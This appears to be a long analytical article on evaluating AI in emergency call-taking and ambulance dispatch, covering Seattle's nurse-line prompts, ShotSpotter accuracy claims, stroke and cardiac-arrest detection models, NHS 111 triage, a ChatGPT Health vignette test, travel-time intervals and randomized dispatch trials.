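### The case for taking calls off dispatchers

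Workload figures matter because the same people usually answer both 911 and the non-emergency line, and many centres don't have enough of them. In New Orleans, about a third of Fasold's budgeted call-taking posts were unfilled. Norfolk, Virginia, was short 16 people out of 83 in August 2026, according to WVTF's *Calling Norfolk police for something that's not an emergency?* (2026). Its 911 manager, Steven Summerlin, nevertheless considers a typical shift adequately staffed. In Volusia, Chitwood said that he couldn't hire people and that few stayed.

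Demand has also grown, with Snohomish County's non-emergency calls rising by 90% in five years. Brian Carrara, a representative of an Oregon centre that answers Salem's police line, told OPB's *Have a non-emergency?* (2026) that the centre had found it was leaving non-emergency callers on hold for up to 25 minutes. The centre wanted its AI to handle at least 40% of calls, and after about a month the AI was handling 60.7%.

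Long waits on non-emergency lines can also cause harm. Max Keenan, Aurelian's chief executive, says he got the idea for the product from a salon owner who gave up on a non-emergency line after a long wait and called 911 instead. If enough people do that, the backlog moves to 911. Since the alternative for these callers is often waiting on hold, an AI that makes a few mistakes could easily serve them better than a person who picks up after 25 minutes.

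All this makes a safety benefit plausible, but there is little evidence of the faster 911 answers that would show it. WTKR's *Norfolk uses artificial intelligence to handle thousands of non-emergency calls* reports that the city's AI handles more than 40% of those calls. Summerlin believes this could eventually speed up emergency response, but he gave no data showing that it had. The gain may also be smaller than the 40% suggests. Norfolk's staff already put 911 calls first, so a non-emergency call delays a 911 call only if every call taker is busy when the 911 call arrives. That will be rare on a well-staffed shift, but it could happen every evening in a centre with a third of its posts empty. The same software might therefore save lives in one city and only reduce frustration in another.

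The narrow scope of these systems limits the harm they can do, but less on a non-emergency line than in New Orleans. The New Orleans tool asks one question about one known crash, while Ava and Lezle handle whatever problem a caller raises. Callers don't always know which number to call, as the case of the passenger with chest pains illustrates.

### Seattle: more diversions, no known outcomes

Seattle's fire department uses AI software from the Danish company Corti to monitor all of its medical calls. When the software classifies a caller as suitable for a nurse line in Texas instead of an immediate ambulance, it sends the dispatcher a message. These live prompts began in December 2023, but callers and the wider public did not know about them until June 2026, when *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) revealed them in the *Seattle Times*.

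The published figure again measured volume. In a 2024 news release from Corti, the department's medical director, Michael Sayre, credited the company's technology with a 50% increase in calls sent to the nurse line. A department spokesperson told Beekman in May 2026 that the increase had been 32%. The department had no measure of whether callers were better or worse off. Sayre had also hoped that the prompts would reduce differences between dispatchers in how often they used the nurse line, but he reported in 2025 that they hadn't. He nonetheless described the system as validated and proposed turning it on for more serious calls.

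More diversions are an improvement only if the additional callers can safely wait. Suppose the department used to divert 1,000 callers a year, of whom 1% needed an ambulance. The prompts add another 320, who are probably more borderline than the first 1,000, and 5% of them need an ambulance. Wrong diversions would then rise from 10 a year to 26, and the department would still report a 32% increase in diversions in its news release.

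Wrongly diverting a caller to Seattle's nurse line can be serious, because the ambulance contractor runs the line and the city's usual response standards don't apply to it. Pamela Hogan called 911 in 2022, was sent to the nurse line and waited more than ten hours for an ambulance. She never received care, and her estate is suing over her death. The AI prompts played no part, because they were introduced later. But the city still wasn't tracking waits on the nurse line in 2026, so nobody can tell how often something similar happens now.

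The department and Corti reply that people make the decisions. Chris Lombard, an assistant chief, told Beekman that the dispatcher has ultimate authority over every call and faces no penalty for ignoring a prompt. This is a substantial safeguard, and it makes Seattle's system quite different from one that diverts callers automatically. But if the prompts caused the claimed 32% increase in diversions, they change what dispatchers decide. As Beekman describes them, the prompts only steer dispatchers towards the nurse line, so a bad prompt encourages under-triage. To measure how often dispatchers reject bad prompts, the department could have clinicians review a sample of prompted calls without seeing what the dispatchers did.

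It is also unknown whether the prompts treat all callers alike. According to FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026), published on 5 November, a city official warned in a 2019 memo that such software could be biased by accent, disability or race, and the department didn't address the warning before using AI on live calls. The official, then the city's chief privacy officer, had recommended equity reviews. NewsBreak's *Experts urge review of AI* reports that these were apparently never completed, and that the city replied that dispatchers make the final decisions and are trained in fairness. The NewsBreak piece is a weak source because it is a summary prepared partly with AI tools, but its account fits the other two.

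KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026) reports that a city council committee questioned fire officials in September 2026, and that councilmember Rob Saka insisted that "humans must be in the loop". Officials are also considering whether to track ambulance waits, according to Beekman. In November, university researchers and civil rights experts called on the city to suspend the prompts until it completed a public evaluation. NewsBreak reports that UW Medicine, the University of Washington's medical system, is evaluating the software but has published no results or timetable. The mayor's office has promised an update on all the city's uses of AI in early 2027. Denmark evaluated a similar model for cardiac arrest first, in a randomized trial by Blomberg and colleagues.

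### ShotSpotter: what an unconfirmed alert means

ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection system, sends out police without anyone having to call. Microphones around a city pick up loud bangs, software and company reviewers decide which are probably gunfire, and the police get an alert with a location. The company, now named SoundThinking, advertises 97% accuracy. In 2021, Edgeworth Analytics, a consulting firm the company paid, published an analysis supporting the figure.

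The analysis counted an alert as correct unless a police department reported an error to ShotSpotter. If officers drove to a corner, found nothing and went back on patrol without telling the company, the alert still counted as correct.

Auditors in two cities looked instead at what officers found when they responded to ShotSpotter alerts. In *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), Chicago's Office of Inspector General examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Police recorded evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 cases, or 9.1%. In New York, the City Comptroller's 2024 audit found that officers responded to 940 alerts in June 2023. They confirmed 122 as shootings, judged 47 to be unfounded and could not confirm the other 771 either way.

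The company objects that an unconfirmed alert isn't a false one. This is a good objection. People who fire a gun into the air tend to leave before the police come, a revolver drops no casings, and witnesses may not want to talk. But it applies equally to the 97%, because an alert that nobody complained about isn't a confirmed one. The New York numbers can give almost any accuracy, depending on what the analyst does with the 771:

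| Treatment of unconfirmed alerts | Alerts counted as correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as false | 122 of 940 | 13% |
| Leave them out | 122 of 169 | 72% |
| Count them as correct | 893 of 940 | 95% |

The true figure lies somewhere between the first row and the last, and narrowing that range would require better checking rather than more alerts of the same kind. Police could search thoroughly after a random sample of alerts, or check street camera footage for that sample, and use the results to estimate what share of the unconfirmed alerts were real.

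Even an exact answer would not settle whether the alerts are worth having. A real gunshot that leaves no victim, casing or witness gives officers little to do when they arrive, so a city might reasonably care more about Chicago's 9.1% than about the accuracy of the microphones. Another city might accept many fruitless trips to reach one wounded person nobody had called about. After their audits, Chicago stopped using ShotSpotter in September 2024, while New York renewed its contract that December.

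## Tests on recorded calls, routine records and written scenarios

Researchers can avoid the problem of unconfirmed outcomes by running software on old calls where they already know what was wrong with the patient. Such tests put no caller at risk, and they make up most of the published research on AI in ambulance dispatch. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reviews 18 studies published since January 2021, found by searching six databases. In 11 of them, researchers built a model from past records and tested it on other records from the same source. Two were randomized trials, two were retrospective evaluations of existing cardiac arrest models, and three used simulated calls or written scenarios.

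None of the 11 model-building studies included an external validation, so they don't show how any of the models would perform in another city. None checked calibration either, which is whether predicted risks match observed frequencies. If a model gives 1,000 calls a 10% risk of stroke, about 100 of them should turn out to be strokes. A model can rank calls perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Suppose a centre sends an ambulance on blue lights whenever the predicted risk is at least 10%. If the model predicts half the true risk for every call, the ranking doesn't change, but a patient with a 15% risk of stroke is scored at 7.5% and doesn't get a blue-light ambulance.

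Lee and colleagues rated all 11 studies at high risk of bias, meaning that weaknesses in design or analysis could have distorted the results. A single reviewer made these ratings, and the team added them only after the journal's referees had commented. The review also left out conference papers, where computer scientists publish much of their work, so it may have missed some better studies. But the lack of external validation in these 11 studies doesn't depend on the ratings.

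Their results vary widely. One model got 19 of 20 test cases right, or 95%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 75% to 99.9%. Another was right in 60.8% of cases, compared with 47.6% for call-centre specialists. It over-triaged less often (31.1% of cases against 45.7%) but under-triaged more often (8.1% against 6.7%). In every 1,000 calls, it would over-triage 146 fewer patients and under-triage 14 more. That is an improvement only if under-triaging a patient does less than about ten times as much harm as over-triaging one.

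### A sample with too many strokes

Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls*, trained a model on 2,980 calls to the emergency medical centre in Bergen, Norway, together with the patients' hospital records and prescriptions. They tested it by cross-validation, dividing the calls into three parts, training the model on two and testing it on the third, and repeating this until each part had served as the test. The model detected 81.0% of strokes, with a specificity of 79.6%.

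Strokes made up 684 of the 2,980 calls, or 23%, because a model needs plenty of stroke calls to learn from. In that sample, 54% of the model's alerts would be for actual strokes. But each year the Bergen centre handles about 56,000 calls, and its area has only about 650 stroke patients. Even if all 650 came through the centre, only 4.5% of alerts would be for strokes, and staff would get about 31 false alerts a day. Raising the alert threshold would reduce that number, but the model would miss more strokes. The team did not tune the threshold and describes the study as exploratory.

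The model also did worse on the calls that had misled the centre's own staff. It detected nine of the 14 strokes they had missed, and it ruled out stroke in only nine of the 41 calls (22%) where they had wrongly suspected one, compared with a specificity of 79.6% for all calls. The first result is only weak evidence of worse performance, because with 14 strokes the 95% interval for sensitivity runs from 35% to 87%. Worse performance is still plausible, since the model gets the same misleading descriptions as the operator. The software's benefit depends on detecting strokes that operators would miss, but overall sensitivity mostly reflects strokes they would have recognised anyway.

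The sample may also be a problem because about half of the strokes came from 2019, while all the other calls came from 2022. The centre's system for handling calls did not change in between, according to the team, but callers' vocabulary probably did, because the Covid pandemic had begun by then. A model could use such differences to separate some of the strokes from the other calls without recognising any symptoms.

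A more general limitation of recordings is that the conversation is fixed. An operator who suspects a stroke may ask whether the patient can lift both arms, and a model that reads the transcript afterwards benefits from her suspicion. Software that would have asked a different question can't be tested on the recording at all, because the caller never answered that question.

### Why 99.9% can be a modest result

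*When the machine is wrong* (Blomberg, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) analyses the errors that Copenhagen's cardiac arrest model made in service. It covers 169,236 calls that the model processed between September 2018 and December 2019. The model flagged 5,811 of them, or 3.4%, as suspected arrests. Its sensitivity was 84.5% and its specificity 97.1%. Lee and colleagues also give its positive predictive value, 17.1%, and its negative predictive value, 99.9%. The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged calls that were not cardiac arrests.

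These percentages imply roughly the following numbers of calls:

| | Cardiac arrest | Anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 994 | 4,817 | 5,811 |
| Not flagged | 182 | 163,243 | 163,425 |
| Total | 1,176 | 168,060 | 169,236 |

The 99.9% is 163,243 divided by 163,425, but the model missed about 182 of 1,176 arrests, or more than one in seven.

When a condition is rare, negative predictive value, like accuracy, depends mostly on the ordinary calls. A model that never flagged anything would score 99.3%, only 0.7 percentage points below a perfect model. A model with the same specificity that caught only half of the arrests would reach 99.6%. For a condition that accounts for one call in 1,000, even the model that never flags anything would reach 99.9%.

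The figure is useful to a dispatcher deciding about a single call. Without the model, the chance that a call involves a cardiac arrest is about 1 in 144. It falls to about 1 in 900 if the model doesn't flag the call. But for someone in cardiac arrest, the relevant figure is the 15.5% chance that the model will miss it.

Trained auditors examined the model's errors. In 31% of the missed arrests, the caller described a completely different condition. In 28%, the caller reported that the patient was breathing normally, and in 23% there was a language barrier.

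The 23% would show that the model does worse with callers who speak little Danish only if language barriers were less common among the arrests it recognised. Out of 1,000 arrests, the model would recognise 845 and miss 155, and about 36 of the missed ones would involve a language barrier. If 10% of the recognised arrests, or about 85, also involved one, the model's sensitivity would be 70% for callers with a language barrier and 86% for everyone else. If the share among recognised arrests were also 23%, sensitivity would be the same for both groups.

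Language barriers slow human call takers too. *BLS 2102 Optimization of DA recognition ScR 2024 data tables* (2024), from the international resuscitation committee ILCOR, describes a study in which it took longer to recognise a cardiac arrest, get the address and start resuscitation when there was a language barrier.

Some of the false alarms were not wasteful, so counting them all as plain errors makes the 17.1% look worse than it is. In 28% of them, the caller had said that the patient was unconscious, and most unconscious patients need an ambulance quickly whether or not their hearts have stopped. In another 13%, the patient had irreversible signs of death.

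Lee and colleagues report that, in the other study of an existing model, the model had a sensitivity of 86% and recognised arrests in a median of 72 seconds, compared with 94 for the dispatchers. This 22-second lead helps only if the dispatcher believes the alert. In the randomized trial by Blomberg and colleagues, alerts did not significantly increase the share of arrests that dispatchers recognised.

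### Judging triage by what happened next

Denmark has a registry that can confirm a cardiac arrest, but no registry lists everyone who urgently needed a doctor, so researchers who want to assess triage in general often use hospital records. Sexton, Grimley and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care*, did this for 98,946 calls to NHS 111, England's non-emergency line, that went to three urgent care providers in the north-west between April 2019 and October 2020.

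Each of these callers went through triage twice. First, a call handler without medical training asked questions from a program called NHS Pathways. A clinician, usually a nurse, then called back and reassessed the patient using a different program, Odyssey. Within 24 hours of the second assessment, about 21% of patients had gone to a hospital emergency department, been admitted to hospital, or both.

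| | Call handler | Clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Calls judged to need care within 2 hours | 70,428 (71%) | 19,984 (20%) |
| Share of those patients who went to an emergency department | 20.8% | 46.0% |
| Sensitivity for emergency department visits, 2-hour level | 78% | 49% |
| Sensitivity for emergency department visits, 6-hour level | 93.5% | 80.4% |
| Sensitivity for hospital admission, 6-hour level | 94.1% | 81.5% |

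The call handlers had higher sensitivity mainly because they judged most calls to be urgent. A call handler who told everyone to see a doctor within six hours would have a sensitivity of 100%. The clinicians sorted patients much better, but they gave high priority to fewer of the most serious cases. Emergency departments classed 3,003 of these patients as needing resuscitation or very urgent care. The call handlers had put 52.5% of them in the one-hour category, while the clinicians had put only 23.2% in that category or the higher emergency category.

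Sexton and colleagues counted a patient as potentially under-triaged if the clinician judged that care could wait more than six hours and the patient was then admitted or classed as very urgent on arrival. This applied to 1,725 patients, or 1.7% of all calls, so a provider with these results could truthfully report that 98.3% of its calls showed no sign of under-triage. But those patients included 16.4% of the people whom emergency departments classed as very urgent or worse, and nearly one in five of those admitted.

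Later hospital use is an imperfect test of whether the triage was right. Over two-thirds of the patients who went to an emergency department went home without being admitted, and many of them may not have needed to go. Nearly 60% of those admitted left within a day, and a few of the apparent under-triage cases were planned admissions. Other patients may have been triaged correctly, then got worse and followed the clinician's advice to go to hospital if that happened.

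Triage also affects the outcome used to judge it. If a nurse tells a patient to go to an emergency department and he goes, her decision counts as correct even if he only had indigestion. If she sends a doctor to his home and the treatment keeps him out of hospital, her decision counts as a false alarm. A patient who was told to wait and died at home would count as someone who didn't need hospital care.

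The sample also leaves out some of the most important decisions. NHS 111 passes only about half of its callers to a clinician for a second assessment, refers about 24% directly to emergency care and advises about 15% to look after themselves. The data exclude callers who were wrongly told to stay at home and never spoke to a clinician, so the call handlers' 94% sensitivity leaves out many of their possible mistakes.

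For buyers of triage software, the study's most useful finding may be how much the results depended on the user. All 253 clinicians used the same program, but after adjusting for differences in patients and calls, the odds that an admission followed a non-urgent assessment were about 16 times as high for a clinician near the top of the range as for one near the bottom. Calls of under five minutes also had higher odds than calls of 10 to 15 minutes, perhaps because the clinicians skipped some questions. A single under-triage rate for the software would therefore be a poor guide to how well it works with a particular clinician.

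A prospective study, which follows patients from the time of triage, can collect better evidence about outcomes. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) found only four such studies that tested automated triage on real patients in primary care. The tools in all four followed written rules or decision trees, and none used machine learning.

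The reported share of safe decisions ranged from 81% to 97.6%, but the studies defined "safe" differently. The highest figure came from a test of a Finnish symptom checker on 877 patients. The tool gave the same urgency as a nurse in only 53.7% of cases and a lower urgency in 17.2%. The study still counted most of those lower ratings as safe, because it classed a rating as unsafe only when the nurse rated the patient urgent and the tool did not. A review of 21 critical cases found that none had compromised a patient's safety. Counting every lower rating as unsafe would reduce the safe share to 82.8%, and counting only exact matches as safe would reduce it to 53.7%.

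The study behind the 81% surveyed 4,456 users of a Dutch app but compared the app's advice with a nurse's for only 126 of them. When Alamoudi and colleagues pooled the three studies that had comparable data, the estimate was 90.8%, with a 95% interval from 31.9% to 99.5%. None of the four studies measured harm directly or compared the tool's accuracy between groups such as men and women.

### Written scenarios: ChatGPT Health

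Written scenarios, or vignettes, avoid some of these problems because doctors decide the right answer in advance. They also let researchers test responses to dangerous conditions without waiting for patients to develop them. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) used vignettes to test a consumer health service that OpenAI launched that January. The service advises the public but does not dispatch ambulances, so the results are evidence about triage by a language model, not about dispatch.

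The team wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and medical history and one that added findings such as blood test results. They ran each of the 60 versions in 16 variations, changing details such as the patient's race and sex, and collected 960 responses. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now. Three doctors had independently chosen the correct level using clinical guidelines.

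For vignettes with a single correct answer, the service did best in the middle of the urgency scale. It was right in 93.0% of responses to cases that could wait for weeks and 76.9% of responses to cases that needed a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. For emergencies, it was right in only 31 of 64 responses. In the other 33 (52%), it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

The 64 responses came from only four vignettes covering two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood).

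| Vignette | Under-triaged responses |
|---|---|
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Asthma, with test results | 13 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 5 of 16 |

Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The team also tested four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), and the service's 128 responses included no under-triage. Adding these to the original 64 would reduce the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. Neither figure estimates the rate among real users with emergencies, because the researchers chose the mix of conditions.

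The asthma result is still alarming because asthma attacks are common and the service failed on this one in almost every variation. Its explanations mentioned that carbon dioxide was building up in the patient's blood, a sign of poor breathing, but treated the danger as not immediate because, for example, he could still speak in full sentences. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the service recognises classic emergencies but fails when the urgency depends on how a condition is likely to develop. That fits the results, but two conditions are too few to establish it.

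The four-level scale may have made the service look worse than it would in ordinary use. The scale had no level between "within 24 to 48 hours" and "now", so the service couldn't recommend seeing a doctor that evening or advise the patient to call an ambulance if his inhaler didn't help within ten minutes. On the other hand, the vignettes were clear and complete, while a frightened person typing on a phone would probably leave things out. The test also covered only one version of the service at one time, and later versions may behave differently.

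Researchers can alter one detail of a vignette and leave the rest alone, which shows what changes an answer. Recordings don't allow this, because no two real calls differ in only one respect. In borderline cases, adding a remark from family or friends that played down the symptoms raised the share of responses that shifted to a different level, from 3.3% to 13.3%, though almost all the new answers were still clinically acceptable. Emergency callers make such remarks too ("he's probably just drunk"), and a dispatch centre could test its own software in the same way.

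The choice of scenarios can also make a test too easy. In a study that Lee and colleagues reviewed, a language model chose which of several ambulance requests should come first. It agreed with a panel of paramedics in 76.5% of all cases and in 93.8% of those where the panel was unanimous. A test that used only the unanimous cases, because they have the clearest answers, would have missed most of the disagreement.

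### Travel times and interval coverage

Average performance can also differ from performance in a particular case after triage, when dispatch software predicts how soon each ambulance can arrive. A single predicted time doesn't show how far off it might be. *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Emergency Medical Dispatch* (Abid, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one ambulance that should take 10 minutes, give or take 5, and another that should take 11, give or take 1. If the patient needs help within 12 minutes, the second ambulance is the safer choice, even though its predicted time is longer.

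A prediction interval gives a range instead of a single time. Its coverage is the share of trips whose actual time falls within the range, so a 90% interval should contain the actual time on nine trips in ten. Conformal prediction can build such intervals from the model's errors on past trips that were not used to train it. With 99 such trips, the software ranks the errors from smallest to largest and uses the 90th as its margin. If that error is 8 minutes, a predicted time of 36 minutes becomes an interval from 28 to 44 minutes.

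The method works because, if the next trip is like the earlier ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. That figure is an average over all trips, and the chance could be lower for long trips or trips at rush hour.

Abid and colleagues tested this on 20,738 ambulance trips from 2020 and 2021 in Skåne, southern Sweden. A fixed margin of 8.8 minutes covered 89.1% of test trips, close to the target. But it covered more than 90% of shorter trips and only about 83% of the longest quarter, because errors grow with distance. A separate margin for each priority level had the same problem.

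A third method, conformalized quantile regression, came much closer to the intended coverage in each setting. It predicts a lower and an upper limit for each trip from details such as distance and time of day, then adjusts the limits using past errors. Its coverage was between 88.9% and 91.6% in all four distance groups. Its intervals were wider, averaging 20.8 minutes from end to end, compared with 17.6 for the fixed margin.

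The gap between overall and local coverage can be much larger. As a simple check, the team calculated one 95% interval from the mean and spread of all travel times and applied it to every trip. The interval, roughly 3 to 72 minutes, covered 96.5% of all trips but only 44.2% of those on routes that appeared five times or fewer in the data. The low coverage isn't surprising, since trips on these routes averaged about 96 minutes, and no sensible dispatch system would use such an interval. Better methods are hard to check on these routes because the data included only 105 such trips, and a 15% test set would contain about 16.

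The data also limit what the results show about emergencies. About 70% of the trips were routine, and only 11% had the highest priority. Before building the model, the team removed 7.3% of the recorded trips, including those with an average speed below 5 km/h or above 150 km/h. Many of these were surely recording errors, such as a crew pressing the "arrived" button late, but an ambulance stuck in snow might also average less than 5 km/h. Removing the trips cut the average error from 4.83 to 4.42 minutes, perhaps partly because the test no longer included the most unusual ones.

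The team divided the trips at random, so the test trips came from the same two years as the training data. Coverage could be worse after a hospital closes or a new road opens. Coverage also doesn't distinguish early arrivals from late ones, although only late ones endanger the patient. A service would do better to report how often ambulances arrive after the upper limit as a separate figure.

Even travel-time ranges that contain the actual time as often as they should may not help a dispatcher choose between two ambulances. *Selective Ambulance Dispatch Under Contextual Travel-Time Uncertainty* (Lin, Long and Nguyen, 2026) simulated trips from two Hong Kong depots to 50 places that either depot might serve. The ranges between Google's optimistic and pessimistic estimates for the two depots overlapped in about 99.5% of simulations. In one simulation, the predicted times were 712 seconds from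 the first depot and 802 from the second, but the simulated trips took 932 and 792. Choosing the shorter prediction would have delayed the ambulance's arrival by 140 seconds.

Even when the intervals overlap, one ambulance may be the better choice. If a traffic jam near the patient would delay both ambulances equally, each travel time is uncertain but the difference between them may not be. Lin and colleagues therefore model delays on nearby roads as related, and propose sending a second ambulance only when it could plausibly arrive earlier by more than a set margin. In replays of past cardiac arrests, this gave shorter travel times than the simpler rules for about the same number of ambulances sent. The replays relied on simulated traffic. In the two-depot example, the "actual" times came from Google's predictions, updated as each simulated ambulance moved along its route.

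## Randomized trials in working dispatch centres

A test on recorded calls can show that software would have detected a cardiac arrest, but not whether a dispatcher would have believed it. Testing that requires a trial in a working control room, where the software shows its advice on randomly chosen calls and hides it on the rest. Lee and colleagues found only two such trials of AI in ambulance dispatch, one in Copenhagen and one in central Sweden. In both, the software advised people, who made the decisions, so neither trial tested a system that dispatches ambulances by itself.

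### Copenhagen: alerts for cardiac arrest

Blomberg and colleagues ran the Copenhagen trial from September 2018 to December 2019. The model analysed emergency calls and recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second, using everything said so far. When the probability passed a set threshold, a computer randomly either showed a conspicuous alert on the dispatcher's main screen or logged it silently. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but if they accepted it, they were to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor immediately.

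The model flagged 5,847 calls, and the team randomized 5,242 of them. The team then excluded 4,588, which left 654 arrests. Of the excluded calls, 4,283 were false alerts, for which the national registry had no confirmed arrest. The team excluded the other 305 for reasons such as a repeat call about the same incident, an arrest that happened in front of an ambulance crew, or a caller who had already started CPR. Excluding calls after randomization can bias a trial, but an alert could hardly have changed any of these facts.

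Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1%) with alerts and 304 of 336 (90.5%) without them. The reported P value is .15, which means that if alerts had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 15% of the time. Some figures differ between the paper's text and its table, and a simple test on these counts gives a P value of about .23. Neither value is near the usual threshold of .05. The counts give a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 percentage points worse with alerts to 6.8 points better.

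Alerts didn't make dispatchers faster either. Dispatchers took an average of about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest in both groups. When they could see the alert, they recognised the arrest 20 seconds after it appeared, compared with 22 seconds after it would have appeared when they couldn't. They gave CPR instructions in 64.8% of calls with alerts and 61.9% without, a difference that could also be due to chance.

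The model itself did as well on live calls as on recordings. Its sensitivity was 85.0%, compared with 84.1% in an earlier retrospective test. It processed 169,049 calls during the trial, of which 1,110 (0.7%) were for confirmed arrests that no ambulance crew had witnessed. The counts in the last two rows follow from the published percentages:

| All processed calls | Dispatchers | Model |
|---|---|---|
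| Sensitivity | 77.5% | 85.0% |
| Specificity | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| Positive predictive value | 55.8% | 17.8% |
| Arrests found, of 1,110 | about 860 | about 944 |
| False alarms | about 680 | about 4,360 |

The model found over 80 more arrests than the dispatchers, but it also raised more than six times as many false alarms. The dispatchers' results appear to include the calls on which they saw an alert, so the comparison is not quite with unaided dispatchers.

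### Why a better detector made little difference

One reason is that dispatchers had little room to improve. The team designed the trial to detect a gain of 10 percentage points, the gap between the model and the dispatchers in the earlier study. But only calls that the model flagged entered the trial, and dispatchers recognised 90.5% of those arrests without help. Even if they had acted on every alert, recognition could have risen by only 9.5 points.

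The trial also included fewer than the planned 356 calls per group. If alerts had halved the number of missed arrests, a trial this size would have had only about a two-in-three chance of detecting the effect. The result is therefore weak evidence that alerts are useless, though it rules out a very large benefit.

Dispatchers also failed to recognise 22 arrests despite an alert on the screen. The team's estimate that acting on every alert would have caught 54 more arrests combines these 22 with the 32 missed in the other group. Blomberg and colleagues think in hindsight that they should have given dispatchers more training, and they recommend making the alerts more specific. The centre's dispatchers saw about five alerts a day between them, and only about one was for a confirmed arrest, so they had some reason to doubt each alert.

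The same dispatchers handled calls in both groups, so they may have learned from the alerts what to listen for and used it on calls without alerts. One aim of the trial, according to *Machine Learning Assisted Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest During Emergency Calls*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of its registry entry, was to find out whether any improvement came from the alerts or from dispatchers' greater focus on cardiac arrest. Greater focus should help both groups equally, so randomizing individual calls isolates the effect of the alert but would not detect a benefit from greater focus.

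The trial also provides no evidence about how dispatchers handle the 15% of arrests that the model misses. The later error analysis of the same model found that these cases often involve misleading descriptions. A dispatcher used to the alerts might be reassured when none appears and stop asking about breathing too soon. Measuring that harm would have required a comparison group working without the model, but every dispatcher worked with it.

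### When the model was down

The centre received 226,130 calls during the trial, but the model processed only 169,049, or 74.7%, because its server was too small for the job. That is equivalent to 92 days of downtime a year. Blomberg and colleagues report that the downtime affected arrests and other calls equally. If so, the share of arrests for which a live alert was possible was

0.85 × 0.747 ≈ 0.635

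or 63.5%.

The model processed 74.7% of the calls, and these included 1,110 arrests. If arrests were equally common in the remaining calls, there were about 1,486 in all. The model flagged about 944, missed 166 while it was running and was down for the other 376, so downtime left more than twice as many arrests without an alert as the model's errors did. The model had higher sensitivity than the dispatchers on the calls it processed. Over all calls, however, it flagged about 63.5% of arrests, while the dispatchers would have recognised 77.5% if they did equally well during the downtime.

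The downtime didn't bias the comparison between the two groups, because a call could enter the trial only when the model was running. The team extended the trial to collect more calls. A larger server would probably fix most of the problem, but the timing of downtime could matter a great deal in other centres. The team reports that the downtime in Copenhagen was spread randomly across the day, whereas one would expect an overloaded server to fail mostly when the centre is busiest.

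A trial can include such gaps by randomizing dispatchers instead of flagged calls. Gude, Valentin and colleagues (2025), in *Video Streaming or Telephone Communication During Emergency Medical Services Dispatch Calls*, did this for live video from the caller's phone, a tool that doesn't automate anything. For four months, ten Danish dispatchers were told to use video on every call, while another ten used only the telephone. The video group established video on 45.6% of its 8,124 calls and didn't try on 35.5%. The most common reason dispatchers recorded for not trying was a communication problem, such as a language barrier.

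The analysis counted all 8,124 calls as video calls anyway. This intention-to-treat analysis estimates the effect of introducing a tool, including the times when nobody uses it. A similar trial of the Copenhagen model would have counted the downtime and the missed arrests. It would also have kept most of what dispatchers learned from the alerts out of the comparison group. With only 20 dispatchers, however, a few unusually cautious people in one group can produce what looks like an effect of the tool. Gude and colleagues reduced that risk by pairing most of the dispatchers on their past records and randomizing within each pair.

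### Sweden: who gets the next ambulance

*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports the MADLAD trial, which tested advice on a different decision: which of two or more waiting patients with low-priority calls the dispatcher should send an ambulance to when one becomes free. The trial ran in Uppsala from February 2021 to December 2024, and a second centre, in Västmanland, joined for the last six months.

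After the dispatcher selected the waiting patients on the screen, the software randomly assigned that decision to one of two groups. In the intervention group, it marked the patient with the highest risk score, in red if the model was confident and orange if it wasn't. In the control group, it calculated the scores but hid them. The dispatcher then discussed the patients with the nurses who had taken the calls, and sent the ambulance. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Machine Learning Assisted Differentiation of Low Acuity Patients at Dispatch (MADLAD)* specifies that staff were encouraged but not required to follow the ranking.

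The model used the answers recorded during the call, the nurses' typed notes and details such as the patient's age. It estimated the chances of four outcomes: an abnormal first assessment by the crew, transport with lights and sirens, treatment by the crew, and either admission to hospital within 72 hours or death within 30 days. The risk score combined these estimates with weights of 4, 2, 1 and 1.

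The researchers judged each decision by the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which hospitals and ambulance services calculate from vital signs such as pulse, breathing and temperature. A decision counted as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient who had the highest NEWS, or tied for the highest, when the crew arrived. Dispatchers chose correctly in 68.3% of 660 situations with the advice and 62.5% of 585 without it. The odds ratio was 1.28 (95% interval 1.00 to 1.63), where 1 means no effect.

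The advice therefore produced about one more correct choice in every 17. Choosing at random would have been correct 55.7% of the time, so dispatchers beat chance by 6.8 percentage points on their own and by 12.6 with the software. It is evidently very hard to tell over the phone which of several low-priority patients is sickest.

Unlike the Copenhagen alerts, this advice clearly changed what people did. Dispatchers sent the ambulance to the model's first choice 80.9% of the time when they could see it, and 54.0% when they couldn't. The advice may have had more effect because dispatchers had asked for it and had to choose someone anyway, whereas the Copenhagen alert appeared in the middle of a call and was usually wrong.

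However, dispatchers followed the model's first choice almost equally often when its confidence was high (81.7%) and when it was low (80.3%), even though that choice was correct in 78.5% of high-confidence cases and 67.4% of low-confidence ones. Spangler and colleagues estimate that 72.2% of choices would have been correct if dispatchers had always followed the model.

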